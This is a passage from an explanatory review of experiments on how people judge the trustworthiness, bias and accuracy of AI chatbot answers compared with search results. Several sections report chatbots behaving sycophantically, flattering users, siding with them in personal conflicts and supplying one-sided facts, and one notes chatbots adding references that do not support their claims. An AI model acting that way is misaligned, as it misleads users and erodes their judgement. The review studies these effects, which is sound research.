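Li and Aral gave another group the AI answers with clickable references. This raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121, compared with the answers without references. By these estimates, adding references more than offset any loss of trust caused by the AI label.

In some of the answers, the researchers replaced one of several references with a broken or irrelevant link. Trust in these answers was only 0.021 points lower, which was not a significant difference. This doesn't show that people would accept a list in which every reference was false.

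*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* comes closer to that test. Participants asked a live chatbot questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have revealed that the sources were irrelevant, or people who already doubted the answers may have been more likely to check.

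Readers probably treat references partly as a sign of effort, like footnotes in a book, which few people follow up. This is reasonable if answers with references are usually better. It becomes a problem when a chatbot can add references that don't support what it has written, because readers then give it credit for evidence it only appears to have.

Another group in Li and Aral's experiment saw answers with coloured highlighting on statements that Google's results did or did not seem to support. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average, and more when it marked only the doubtful statements. According to the abstract, people trusted the answers less whether the AI's confidence was high or low. But no version highlighted only the well-supported statements, so highlighting the doubtful ones could account for the whole drop.

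### Label and format in the same experiment

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues varied the label and the format separately. In February 2024 they showed 1,059 Germans the same accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half believed it came from a chatbot called ChatAI, and half believed it came from a scientist answering questions online. Within each half, some people saw a chat that unfolded gradually, with signs that someone was typing, and others saw everything at once under headings.

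Readers trusted the source less when it was labelled a chatbot than when it was labelled a scientist. They rated its trustworthiness 5.11 out of 7 as a chatbot and 5.64 as a scientist, and the credibility of the information 4.96 and 5.38, respectively. Presenting the text as an unfolding chat raised both ratings, whether readers thought the source was a machine or a person.

The scientist seemed more objective than the chatbot, although the researchers had expected the opposite, in line with the machine heuristic. The unfolding chat strengthened the impression of objectivity, whereas they had expected a humanlike conversation to weaken it, as Sundar predicts. They suggest that a quick reply seems honest because it leaves little time to invent something misleading.

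At least for an uncontroversial topic like sunscreen, a conversational manner can itself make a source seem impartial, which may help explain why chatbots can seem both human-like and unbiased. But people's ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness were so closely correlated that many may not have distinguished the two. In Li and Aral's study, which used the word "biased", people's answers were more independent of their trust ratings, perhaps because half of the questions were about political disputes.

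The label and the format can thus shift average credibility in opposite directions. A real chatbot has both, which may be why the two effects nearly cancelled out in some studies. Their effects on discernment, the ability to tell accurate texts from inaccurate ones, needn't cancel out. Suppose people rate accurate texts at 5 and inaccurate ones at 4. If an AI label lowers both ratings by 0.3 and a chat format raises only the rating of inaccurate texts by 0.3, the ratings become 4.7 and 4.0. People then trust the texts less on average, and the gap between accurate and inaccurate texts shrinks from 1 to 0.7.

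Reminding people to be sceptical of AI therefore may not help them much. A warning improves discernment only if it lowers the credibility of inaccurate texts more than that of accurate ones. In their first study, with 508 people, Greussing and colleagues added a general warning that ChatAI's data sources were unknown. The warning had no significant effect on trust or credibility, and more than half of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered it. The text was accurate, so ignoring the warning did no harm.

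Frequent AI users gave chatbot answers higher ratings in the studies by Greussing and colleagues and by Li and Aral. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found no such relationship, but their result is based on only the 146 people in their ChatGPT group, so they could have missed a modest one. None of the three studies found that heavy users were better at rejecting false information, but only Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero tested anything close to that.

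### Most comparisons left out the search page

None of these experiments compared a chatbot with an ordinary page of search results.

| Study | What the AI version was compared with | How the AI version appeared | Errors in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderl and colleagues | Encyclopedia page and voice assistant | Video of a chatbot typing | Planted in half of the answers |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | Online article and forum post | Still image of a chat | Two of four claims false |
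| Huschens and colleagues | Encyclopedia page and plain text | Still image of a chat | No major ones |
| Li and Aral | Boxed answer in Google's style | AI summary, without a chat | Unplanned, in two of nine answers |
| Greussing and colleagues | Scientist answering online | Unfolding chat, or everything at once | None |

Li and Aral came closest, but their "traditional search" was a single answer in a box, so they compared two kinds of Google answer. An earlier study did include Google results but compared them with Alexa, not a chatbot, according to a summary by its co-author Utz in *Hearing or Reading*. People again missed more contradictions when they heard the information than when they read it.

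Search results pages are hard to include in these experiments. A results page shows several short texts by different authors and a chatbot gives one longer text, so it is hard to keep the words the same without losing what makes a search page different. An encyclopedia entry or an article is a fair substitute for the page someone reads after clicking a link, but it leaves out the choice of which link to click and the chance of noticing that two websites disagree.

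Researchers could imitate a real search page more closely by dividing one text among several search results. For example, an answer about appendicitis might list the usual symptoms and then claim that most patients don't have them. In a chat, both statements would come from the same source, and a reader might miss the contradiction. On a search page, they could come from two websites, and the reader would have to decide which to believe.

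## Experiments on friendly, flattering and slanted chatbots

While the experiments on format and labels mostly kept the wording the same, other researchers have made chatbots warmer, chattier, more flattering or more one-sided. Their results help show whether people trust a chatbot more when it seems more human, and whether they notice when it isn't impartial. A human manner raises trust only sometimes. Agreeing with the user raises it more reliably, and people often overlook a slant that matches their own opinion.

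### Personality and credibility

In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) showed 190 people screenshots of a chatbot answering three everyday questions: which landmarks to visit in Iceland, how to make garlic lemon spaghetti, and what happens in the film *Song of the Sea*. GPT-4 had rewritten the answers in the style of a person high or low in one of the "Big Five" personality traits, with instructions to keep the information the same. Each participant saw one trait, at a high level for one question and a low level for another, plus one answer in the model's ordinary style. Participants rated how believable, accurate, trustworthy, complete and biased the answers seemed, and the study combined these ratings into a credibility score.

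| Trait | Credibility when high (1 to 7) | Credibility when low (1 to 7) | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 | 0.87 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 | 0.63 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 | 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 | 0.41 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 | 0.15 (not significant) |

All of these are human traits, so the experiment doesn't compare a human-like chatbot with a machine-like one. It does show that "more human" is too vague to predict credibility. The sociable, enthusiastic chatbot lost credibility, although Byeon and colleagues had expected it to gain some, as such people often do. Being organised and thorough raised credibility the most, and people also want those qualities in things that aren't human-like, such as instruction manuals.

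The conscientious answers were also better. They averaged 208 words, against 141 for the careless ones, and the conscientious recipe gave exact measurements and times, while the careless one told readers to boil the spaghetti "'till it's not crunchy". Readers who found the careless recipe less credible may have been judging its content rather than the chatbot's personality.

The result for agreeableness has a similar problem, because the disagreeable chatbot was rude about the film. The difference in credibility may come more from rudeness lowering it than from warmth raising it. The ordinary answers could have settled this, but the researchers left them out of the main comparison because participants didn't reliably place them between the high and low versions. The warm answers scored below the calm and the reserved answers that other groups saw. This comparison is loose, with only about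 38 people in each group, but it suggests that rudeness has the larger effect.

A second analysis used participants' own ratings of the chatbot's personality and considered all five traits together. Each extra point of perceived conscientiousness was associated with 0.44 more points of credibility, and each extra point of agreeableness with 0.12. Extraversion no longer had a clear effect (P = 0.06). However, participants rated the personality after the answer, so finding an answer credible could have made the chatbot seem conscientious.

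### Friendliness combined with flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or balance. This happens partly because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Researchers can vary sycophancy separately from friendliness, because sycophancy changes what the chatbot says and friendliness is a matter of tone.

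In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 Americans each discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Half of the chatbots started with a balanced view and then moved towards the user's opinion, while the others stayed balanced. Within each half, some were warm and enthusiastic and others neutral and detached. Afterwards people rated the chatbot on seven-point scales, including three items on authenticity, such as whether it was pretending to please its users.

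| Perceived authenticity (1 to 7) | Stayed balanced | Moved towards the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly chatbot | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Detached chatbot | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Flattery made the friendly chatbot seem less authentic but made the detached one seem more authentic. One participant compared the friendly, flattering chatbot to a "yes man", whom people tend not to take seriously. Agreement from a detached speaker may seem more sincere because the speaker has made no other effort to be liked.

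The two effects went in opposite directions, and the difference between them was statistically significant (P = 0.033) but small, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in ratings. Sun and Wang also describe the drop for the friendly chatbot as significant, but judging by their standard errors, neither change would be significant by itself (P is roughly 0.09 for the friendly chatbot and 0.19 for the detached one). The experiment is better evidence that tone alters the effect of flattery than that flattery lowers a friendly chatbot's ratings.

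The evidence about trust is even less direct. According to the abstract, flattery lowered trust in the friendly chatbot, but this finding comes from a mediation analysis, not a comparison of the groups' average trust. In that analysis, the effect of friendliness on cognitive trust through authenticity was 0.16 points lower when the chatbot also flattered (plausible range 0.01 to 0.37).

When a chatbot shifted to agree with them, people also felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws in what it said. This was associated with about 0.25 points more cognitive trust. A flattering, friendly chatbot could therefore lose some trust by seeming fake and regain it by being easy to talk to. Sun and Wang don't report which effect was larger overall.

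Friendliness made the chatbot feel more like a social being (4.10 against 3.56), and people who felt this more strongly trusted it more. This is the clearest support in these experiments for the idea that a human manner raises trust, but it is modest, and like the other mediation results it can't show that the feeling caused the trust.

### A human manner and a human author

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both a human-like style and a human label in a larger set of experiments. The experiments used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had blamed the writer in all four, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side.

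In the first experiment, 804 people imagined being the writer and read a reply that either supported or criticised what the writer had done. The reply was either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. In the second, 801 people read one of the neutral replies, and the researchers told half of them that a person had written it. In the third, 800 people talked for eight turns with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to either defend or condemn each person's behaviour.

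The researchers measured performance trust (how capable and dependable the adviser seemed) and moral trust (how truthful, genuine and well-meaning it seemed) on scales from 0 to 7. The two kinds resemble cognitive and affective trust.

| What changed | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive instead of critical reply, first experiment | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Supportive instead of critical reply, second experiment | +0.68 | +0.68 |
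| Supportive instead of critical chatbot, real conflict | +0.43 | +0.45 |
| Human instead of AI named as author | +0.56 | +1.09 |
| Human-like instead of neutral style | Not significant | Not significant |

People trusted advice about personal conflicts more when they believed a human had written it, especially on moral grounds, but a human-like style made no significant difference overall. So a chatbot doesn't seem to gain the trust people give to a human adviser just by writing like one. People might value a human author less for a question about train times, where it matters less whether the adviser cares.

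The human-like style's one effect was to reduce the gain in moral trust from support by 0.57 points. If the 0.61-point gain in the table is for the neutral style, as the figures suggest, then support barely raised moral trust in a warm chatbot. The effect was only just statistically significant, but it is in line with Sun and Wang's result. Both experiments suggest that flattery seems less sincere when combined with warmth.

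People in the second experiment trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed human, but its replies changed their judgement of the dispute about as much. In the third experiment, people who had talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

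Supportive chatbots are common outside the laboratory. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had blamed, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do this more or less often. Reddit users' judgment is also only one standard, so a model that disagrees with it isn't always flattering the writer.

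### Agreement can look like impartiality

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested perceived bias most directly. In three experiments, a total of 3,285 Americans had short conversations with a chatbot about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. They saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased.

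*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments in which one chatbot had instructions to affirm the participant's perspective, and another to question it and open the participant up to alternatives. In the first experiment, some people instead talked to GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5, and the third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, so the results don't depend on a single model.

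*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot that agreed with people made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot that challenged people made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These shifts are small, but they came from one brief conversation. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so the effect may differ between chatbots.

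Sycophantic chatbots usually provide both one-sided facts and approval. The third experiment separated the two by having some agreeing chatbots supply facts that supported the participant and others only express approval. One-sided facts did most to make attitudes more extreme, while approval did most to make the conversation enjoyable.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes the agreeing and challenging chatbots as equally biased in opposite directions, and calls people's failure to see this a "bias blind spot". If the two were equally slanted, the amount of slant can't explain the difference in ratings. Agreement is the obvious explanation, although tone could contribute. A chatbot that keeps questioning someone may seem more likely to have an agenda than one that says "good point", whichever side it takes.

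It can be reasonable to judge a source by whether it agrees with you. Suppose you are 80 percent sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, and you consult a source that is equally likely to be fair or biased. A fair source is right 90 percent of the time, while a biased source may answer yes or no regardless of the truth.

A fair source would agree with this person 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a biased one 50 percent of the time. The chance that the source is fair therefore rises from 50 percent to about 60 percent if it agrees (0.74 ÷ 1.24) and falls to about 34 percent if it disagrees (0.26 ÷ 0.76). A perfectly rational person would think a source that disagrees is more likely to be biased, with no evidence except the disagreement. But this inference is only as reliable as the person's confidence is justified, and people with firm, conflicting opinions about abortion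 or gun control can't all be right.

### How often people notice flattery

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI objective at the same rate. This suggests that they couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable, though the experiments offer less evidence of this than some accounts suggest.

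In an earlier version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), participants wrote down their impressions, and GPT-4o counted how many comments called the AI objective, fair or unbiased. The share was 7 percent for the sycophantic AI and 8 percent for the other, not a significant difference (P = 0.18). These shares are not ratings of objectivity, because more than nine in ten people in each group didn't mention it, and how they would have rated it is unknown. The researchers call the analysis limited and exploratory.

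Both chatbots in the live conversations were instructed to take a side. One was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified, whatever the user had done. Some people in both groups still called their chatbot objective. This is good evidence that a one-sided chatbot can seem objective, but it doesn't show that people mistook a flattering chatbot for an impartial one, because there was no impartial chatbot to compare it with.

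Sycophancy may be hard to recognise partly because of its wording. According to Stanford, sycophantic models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. When one user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model replied that these actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. A friend who said "you did nothing wrong" would be easier to recognise as taking sides.

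In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate the adviser's objectivity. Those who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by its support, becoming more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. Seeing the adviser as objective may have made people take its support more seriously. Or people who badly wanted to hear that they were right may have been both more affected and more likely to call the adviser objective.

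When researchers ask directly, people show a slight awareness that a chatbot is adjusting its opinions to match theirs. Sun and Wang's participants rated how much their chatbot had done this, and the average was 4.58 out of 7 for the chatbot that adjusted and 4.01 for the one that didn't. The difference was small but statistically significant. Some who noticed didn't mind, because they took the agreement as a sign that their arguments were good.

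*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had 24 people solve problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most couldn't tell the two styles of response apart. Another five noticed small differences but put them down to things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. Yet when the researchers asked about chatbots in everyday life, half the participants described a chatbot contradicting itself to keep agreeing with them. It seems people can know about sycophancy in general and still miss it in the conversation they are having.

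Participants in that study also found the less sycophantic chatbot more engaging and said it offered more alternative ideas. This doesn't fit well with the preference for agreement in the other experiments, perhaps because someone trying to solve a problem needs suggestions more than approval. The sample was tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that people always like flattery.

### Slanted answers about unfamiliar politicians

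In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked 1,736 Americans about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. The participants were unlikely to have opinions about these candidates by which to judge a political chatbot. They read short neutral biographies and chose a candidate, then got information slanted towards one of the two and chose again.

The experiments came before ChatGPT, and none used a conversational language model. In the first, people used an imitation of Google with slanted search results, sometimes with a slanted answer box on top. In the second, the answer box was slanted but the results below it were balanced. In the third, people asked an imitation of Alexa questions and heard its answers.

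The researchers measured the growth in the favoured candidate's vote as a percentage of its starting level. If 50 out of 100 people chose a candidate at first and 69 did afterwards, the rise is 38 percent, because 19 is 38 percent of 50. The slanted answer box produced a rise of about 38 percent. A single spoken answer produced a rise of 44 percent, and six produced a rise of 66 percent.

These numbers are striking, but participants knew almost nothing else about the candidates. According to one answer, the favoured candidate wanted closer ties with the United States, while the opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. An American with no other information might reasonably change sides after hearing that from any source. It would presumably have much less effect on an Australian who had followed the campaign.

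To see who noticed the slant, Epstein and colleagues asked participants whether anything had "bothered" them and searched the replies for words such as "biased" or "skewed". This method avoids suggesting bias to participants, but it misses those who noticed a slant and didn't mind it. About 5 percent reported bias after one spoken answer, 24 percent after four and 41 percent after six.

When one of four answers favoured the other candidate, reports of bias fell from 24 to 5 percent, but the effect on votes barely changed (59.5 percent and 59.2 percent). People seem to have been looking for a pattern without exceptions. Adding a token sentence for the other side might hide a chatbot's slant in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

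Epstein and colleagues conclude that noticing the slant lowers people's trust in an answer box or a voice assistant but raises their trust in search results. They inferred trust from how far votes moved among people who did and didn't report bias, rather than asking people how much they trusted the tools.

| What people saw | People who reported bias | Rise in vote among them | Rise in vote among the others |
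|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted search results | 41 of 208 | 68.8% | 39.5% |
| Slanted search results and answer box | 58 of 213 | 76.9% | 40.7% |
| Slanted answer box, balanced results | 23 of 119 | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| One slanted spoken answer | 7 of 142 | 33.3% | 44.3% |
| Four slanted spoken answers | 36 of 153 | 21.7% | 75.0% |
| Six slanted spoken answers | 59 of 145 | 63.3% | 67.4% |

The evidence for lost trust is weak. Only two of the last four rows show votes moving significantly less among people who noticed, and in one of those rows only 23 people noticed. A 12.5 percent rise in a group that small is a net gain of one or two votes. With six spoken answers, where the most people noticed, noticing made almost no difference.

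The pattern for slanted search results is more consistent. In both groups, people who noticed the slant changed their views much more than those who didn't. Epstein and colleagues think people have learned to trust whatever a search engine ranks highly, after years of finding correct answers near the top of the page. A simpler explanation is that people who read more of the slanted pages were both more likely to notice the slant and more exposed to its arguments. The experiment can't rule this out because participants chose how much to read.

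### What a bias rating measures

These experiments suggest that people judge bias in at least two ways. They compare the answer with their own opinion if they have one, and otherwise look for signs in the answer itself, such as every point favouring the same side. Researchers who ask only "Is this tool biased?" in a questionnaire mix these two kinds of judgement.

This can make people look better at detecting slant than they are. Suppose readers rate a balanced answer 3 out of 7 for bias, an answer slanted against them 6, and an answer slanted in their favour 2. If half the readers agree with the slant, slanted answers average 4, one point above the balanced answer. Yet these readers detect slant only when it goes against them, and they rate an answer slanted in their favour as less biased than the balanced one.

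Researchers could ask readers which side an answer favours and record each reader's own opinion. This would help to show whether a perceived slant comes from the answer or the reader. If supporters of both parties say that an answer leans left, it probably has a visible slant. If each party thinks that it leans towards the other, the ratings reflect the readers more than the answer. This matters for ordinary chatbots too, because models can lean to one side on political topics without being told to. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites Westwood and colleagues (2025), among others, on this point.

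Epstein and colleagues took another approach, choosing topics on which few people have firm opinions. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on slanted information and sycophancy in AI-supported search that used ranked-choice voting, a lesser-known policy, as its topic. Such topics make it easier to see whether people notice a slant, but they show less about how people judge a chatbot on subjects they care about, where agreement probably matters most.

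### Could agreement explain why search engines seem more biased?

Mendel and colleagues found that people saw search engines as more biased than chatbots. Agreement with the user might explain part of the difference. A chatbot gives a single answer and can adapt it to what the user has said. A page of search results usually shows several sources, and someone with a firm opinion will often object to at least one of them. Showing more points of view could therefore make a search engine seem more biased.

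But people can also get agreement from a search engine by typing a slanted query, as the man with the bamboo utensils did. Agreement also can't easily explain why Mendel and colleagues' respondents thought search results benefited advertisers more. Many people with a health question have no opinion to defend, although they may hope, for example, that a lump is harmless. A chatbot might seem fairer to them because it reassures them, but nobody has tested this.

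Random assignment lets the experiments with modern chatbots show the effects of making a chatbot friendlier or more agreeable. But none of them included a page of links, so they can't show whether people would trust the same chatbot more or less than Google, where habit, advertisements and publishers' names also affect judgement. Epstein and colleagues did use search results, but with different candidates and questions from those in the voice experiment, so even their results don't isolate the difference between a list and a spoken answer.

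Researchers could test why chatbots seem less biased than search engines by recording people's opinions and then having them ask both tools the same question. Outside judges with opposing views could rate how balanced each answer and each page of results was. If chatbots seem fairer because they agree with their users, people whose opinions the chatbot contradicts should stop seeing it as fairer. If advertisements explain the difference, the search engine should seem more biased even to people who agree with everything on the page.

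## Whether people accept wrong answers and when they check

In experiments that record decisions instead of ratings, people often accept a chatbot's wrong answers (overreliance) and also reject or ignore many right ones (underreliance). Many people check a chatbot's answers, but they don't check wrong answers any more often than right ones.

Whether trusting a chatbot too much or too little leads to more wrong answers depends on how often it is right. Suppose it is right on 90 of 100 questions. Someone who accepts every answer ends up with 10 wrong ones. A more sceptical person who corrects half of the chatbot's errors, but also rejects one in ten of its right answers and believes something false instead, ends up with 14 (5 + 9). If the chatbot is right only half the time, the same sceptic ends up with 30 wrong answers (25 + 5), compared with 50 for the person who accepts everything.

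### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each question appeared with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot and links to sources. The chatbot was wrong on three randomly chosen questions and right on the other three. Some people had a neutral chatbot, and others had a warm one that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" People could ask the chatbot further questions, press a button that opened ordinary Google results, or use any other tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

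One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but about half of the participants saw the chatbot answer "Asian elephants". The elephant study came five years later and became more famous, and several sources wrongly call it the first. Someone who checked the chatbot's answer could therefore easily find a web page with the same mistake.

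The researchers' statistical models can be turned into rough percentages for a typical participant using the neutral chatbot on a question of typical difficulty. When the chatbot was right, this person had about a 75 percent chance of choosing its answer. When it was wrong, they had about a 35 percent chance of choosing its answer and only about a 15 percent chance of choosing the right one. People who rejected a wrong answer often chose another wrong one, because two of the three remaining options were also wrong. The averages across all participants were probably less extreme.

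So participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones. Some of the apparent overreliance may have been reasonable. One question was in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The official answer was 2009, for France, and the chatbot's "wrong" answer was 2000, for Estonia. Yazan and colleagues say Estonia would be correct if the question were about declaring access a human right, without the word "basic". Participants did worse on this question than on any other.

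### Who checked, and whether it helped

Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. All but 13 percent visited a page or sent the chatbot a message. People checked far more here than in Yun and Bickmore's survey, where about one in five chatbot users said they cross-checked health information. But every page here had a search button, and participants knew the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusual.

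How often people checked the chatbot's answers did not detectably depend on whether the answers were right. People were somewhat more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they were not very accurate at judging this. Those who thought a question was hard were more likely to reject the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and they did slightly worse overall.

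People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary websites, with odds about 15 times lower for each standard deviation increase in trust. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to trust people had before the task, but they measured trust afterwards. Someone who checked six answers and found several wrong would probably report less trust, so part of the link could exist because checking lowered trust.

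The researchers describe people who checked ordinary websites every time, and preferred them to the chatbot, as showing underreliance. That seems too harsh, because checking a right answer takes time but is underreliance only if the person then rejects the answer. The researchers also cite as underreliance one participant's comment that chatbots "were mostly wrong". This was only a slight exaggeration, since the chatbot in the experiment was wrong on half of the questions.

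Visiting more AI sources, including other chatbots and Google's AI summaries, predicted accuracy, but visiting more ordinary web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking one AI tool with another could be useful, since chatbots can search and combine many pages quickly.

The evidence for seeking a second AI opinion is mixed. People who consulted other AI sources more often were more accurate. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted those sources more than usual, and we would expect a difference there too if second opinions improved answers. People who use several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task. Or they may have sought second opinions mainly on questions they found hard, which would hide a real benefit.

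The link with accuracy was also clearer when the first chatbot was right than when it was wrong, although the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a second AI source mostly reassures people about right answers, which would reduce underreliance more than overreliance.

The result for web search is even less general. The researchers wrote most of the questions themselves, looking for topics on which sources conflict, and chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so search was bound to do badly. Searching should help much more when most web pages are right and the chatbot has invented its answer.

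### Choosing a car with AI search or ordinary search

Yazan and colleagues gave everyone a chatbot, so their experiment can't show whether people would have done better with a search engine alone. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and choose one car from each pair they were shown. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so each choice had a correct answer. Some people had a search engine that returned links, and the rest had a tool running on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

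The first four choices were routine. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The AI tool often gave its cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down, which made the better car look worse.

| Result | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on routine choices | 92% | 95% |
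| Correct on the misleading choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On routine choices, people took half as long without losing accuracy, and there was little sign of underreliance. On the misleading choice, their accuracy was about the same as chance. Yet the two groups rated the reliability of their results almost equally, so many people who had been misled apparently didn't realise it.

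All 51 people in the AI group ended up with the answer the tool gave them. Thirty asked a single question, and 23 of those got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. Most of the 23 had pasted in the task's main question, while people who reworded it tended to get the right answer. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got accurate information and chose correctly. But nobody who received a wrong answer asked again to check it. The people who chose correctly had asked in a way the tool could handle, rather than catching a mistake it had made.

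This tool was not conversational. It couldn't refer to earlier questions and was instructed to behave as a search engine. People can therefore rely too much on a quick, direct AI answer with no sources beside it, even without any feeling of talking to someone. The comparison is also a little unfair to today's AI search, because the experiment took place in spring 2023 and the tool didn't search the web or show links.

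### Highlighting doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a visual warning would help. They gave 120 people an AI tool running on GPT-3, an older model that reports the probability it assigned to each piece of text it produced. For one group, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if its probability was 50 percent or less. A second group also saw the more probable measurements in green, and a third saw no colours.

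Among people who saw no colour highlighting, 26 percent got the misleading choice right, compared with 53 percent of those who saw red highlighting and 58 percent of those who saw both colours. Most people who saw a red number asked again, which took a little longer. Accuracy on the routine choices stayed high in all three groups, so the warnings don't seem to have made people reject right answers.

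This result is more encouraging than Li and Aral's finding that coloured highlighting lowers trust. In this experiment, highlighting helped people make better decisions because it led them to recheck the numbers that needed it.

However, the researchers had made checking unusually useful. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the misleading task, so anyone who asked again could expect accurate information. A real chatbot may repeat its mistake. Its probabilities may also predict its errors poorly, in which case people would recheck correct numbers marked in red and overlook wrong ones marked in green.

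### Right medical suggestions that people left out

Underreliance is easier to see in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache, and were asked to imagine being the patient. They had to choose the care they needed, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care and listed the relevant conditions.

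Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service's.

The chatbot users did no better than the fourth group at choosing the level of care. Overall, about 43 percent of choices were correct. People in the fourth group were better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models contained much more knowledge than these results suggest, but much of it didn't make it into the users' answers.

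| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model read the full description itself | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the chatbot's replies to participants | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In participants' final answers | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The first drop had little to do with trust. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the person's first message left out important information, and in seven of those the person added more symptoms later. The chatbots also misread some messages and gave inconsistent advice. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

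The second drop looks more like underreliance. In roughly half, or perhaps more, of the conversations where the chatbot named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer didn't include one. Some people may have rejected the right suggestion, and others may have forgotten it or listed only the first condition that seemed to fit.

Participants had a hard choice because the chatbots usually mixed right suggestions with wrong ones. The chatbots named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39 percent were relevant. They would have done almost as well by picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. The same person could therefore rely on the chatbot too much and too little at once, by keeping a wrong suggestion and dropping a right one.

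Trusting the chatbots more would not have solved this problem, because most of their suggestions were irrelevant. A chatbot that asked more questions and then made clear which condition was most likely might have helped more. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do this better, but their higher scores on medical tests aren't evidence that they do. Bean and colleagues found that scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models.

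The participants were also imagining symptoms that a stranger had written down. People who are ill can feel where it hurts and answer questions that the description doesn't cover, but they may be too frightened to think clearly.

### More confidence, even with the wrong answer

People can also become more confident as they search, whether or not they find the right answer. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025), 22 people, mostly from a German university's networks, answered four yes-or-no questions about medical treatments. A web search tool and a GPT-3.5 chatbot appeared side by side, and people could use either or both. They answered each question and rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after searching. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies.

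| Question | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? (No) | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent tooth decay? (Yes) | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
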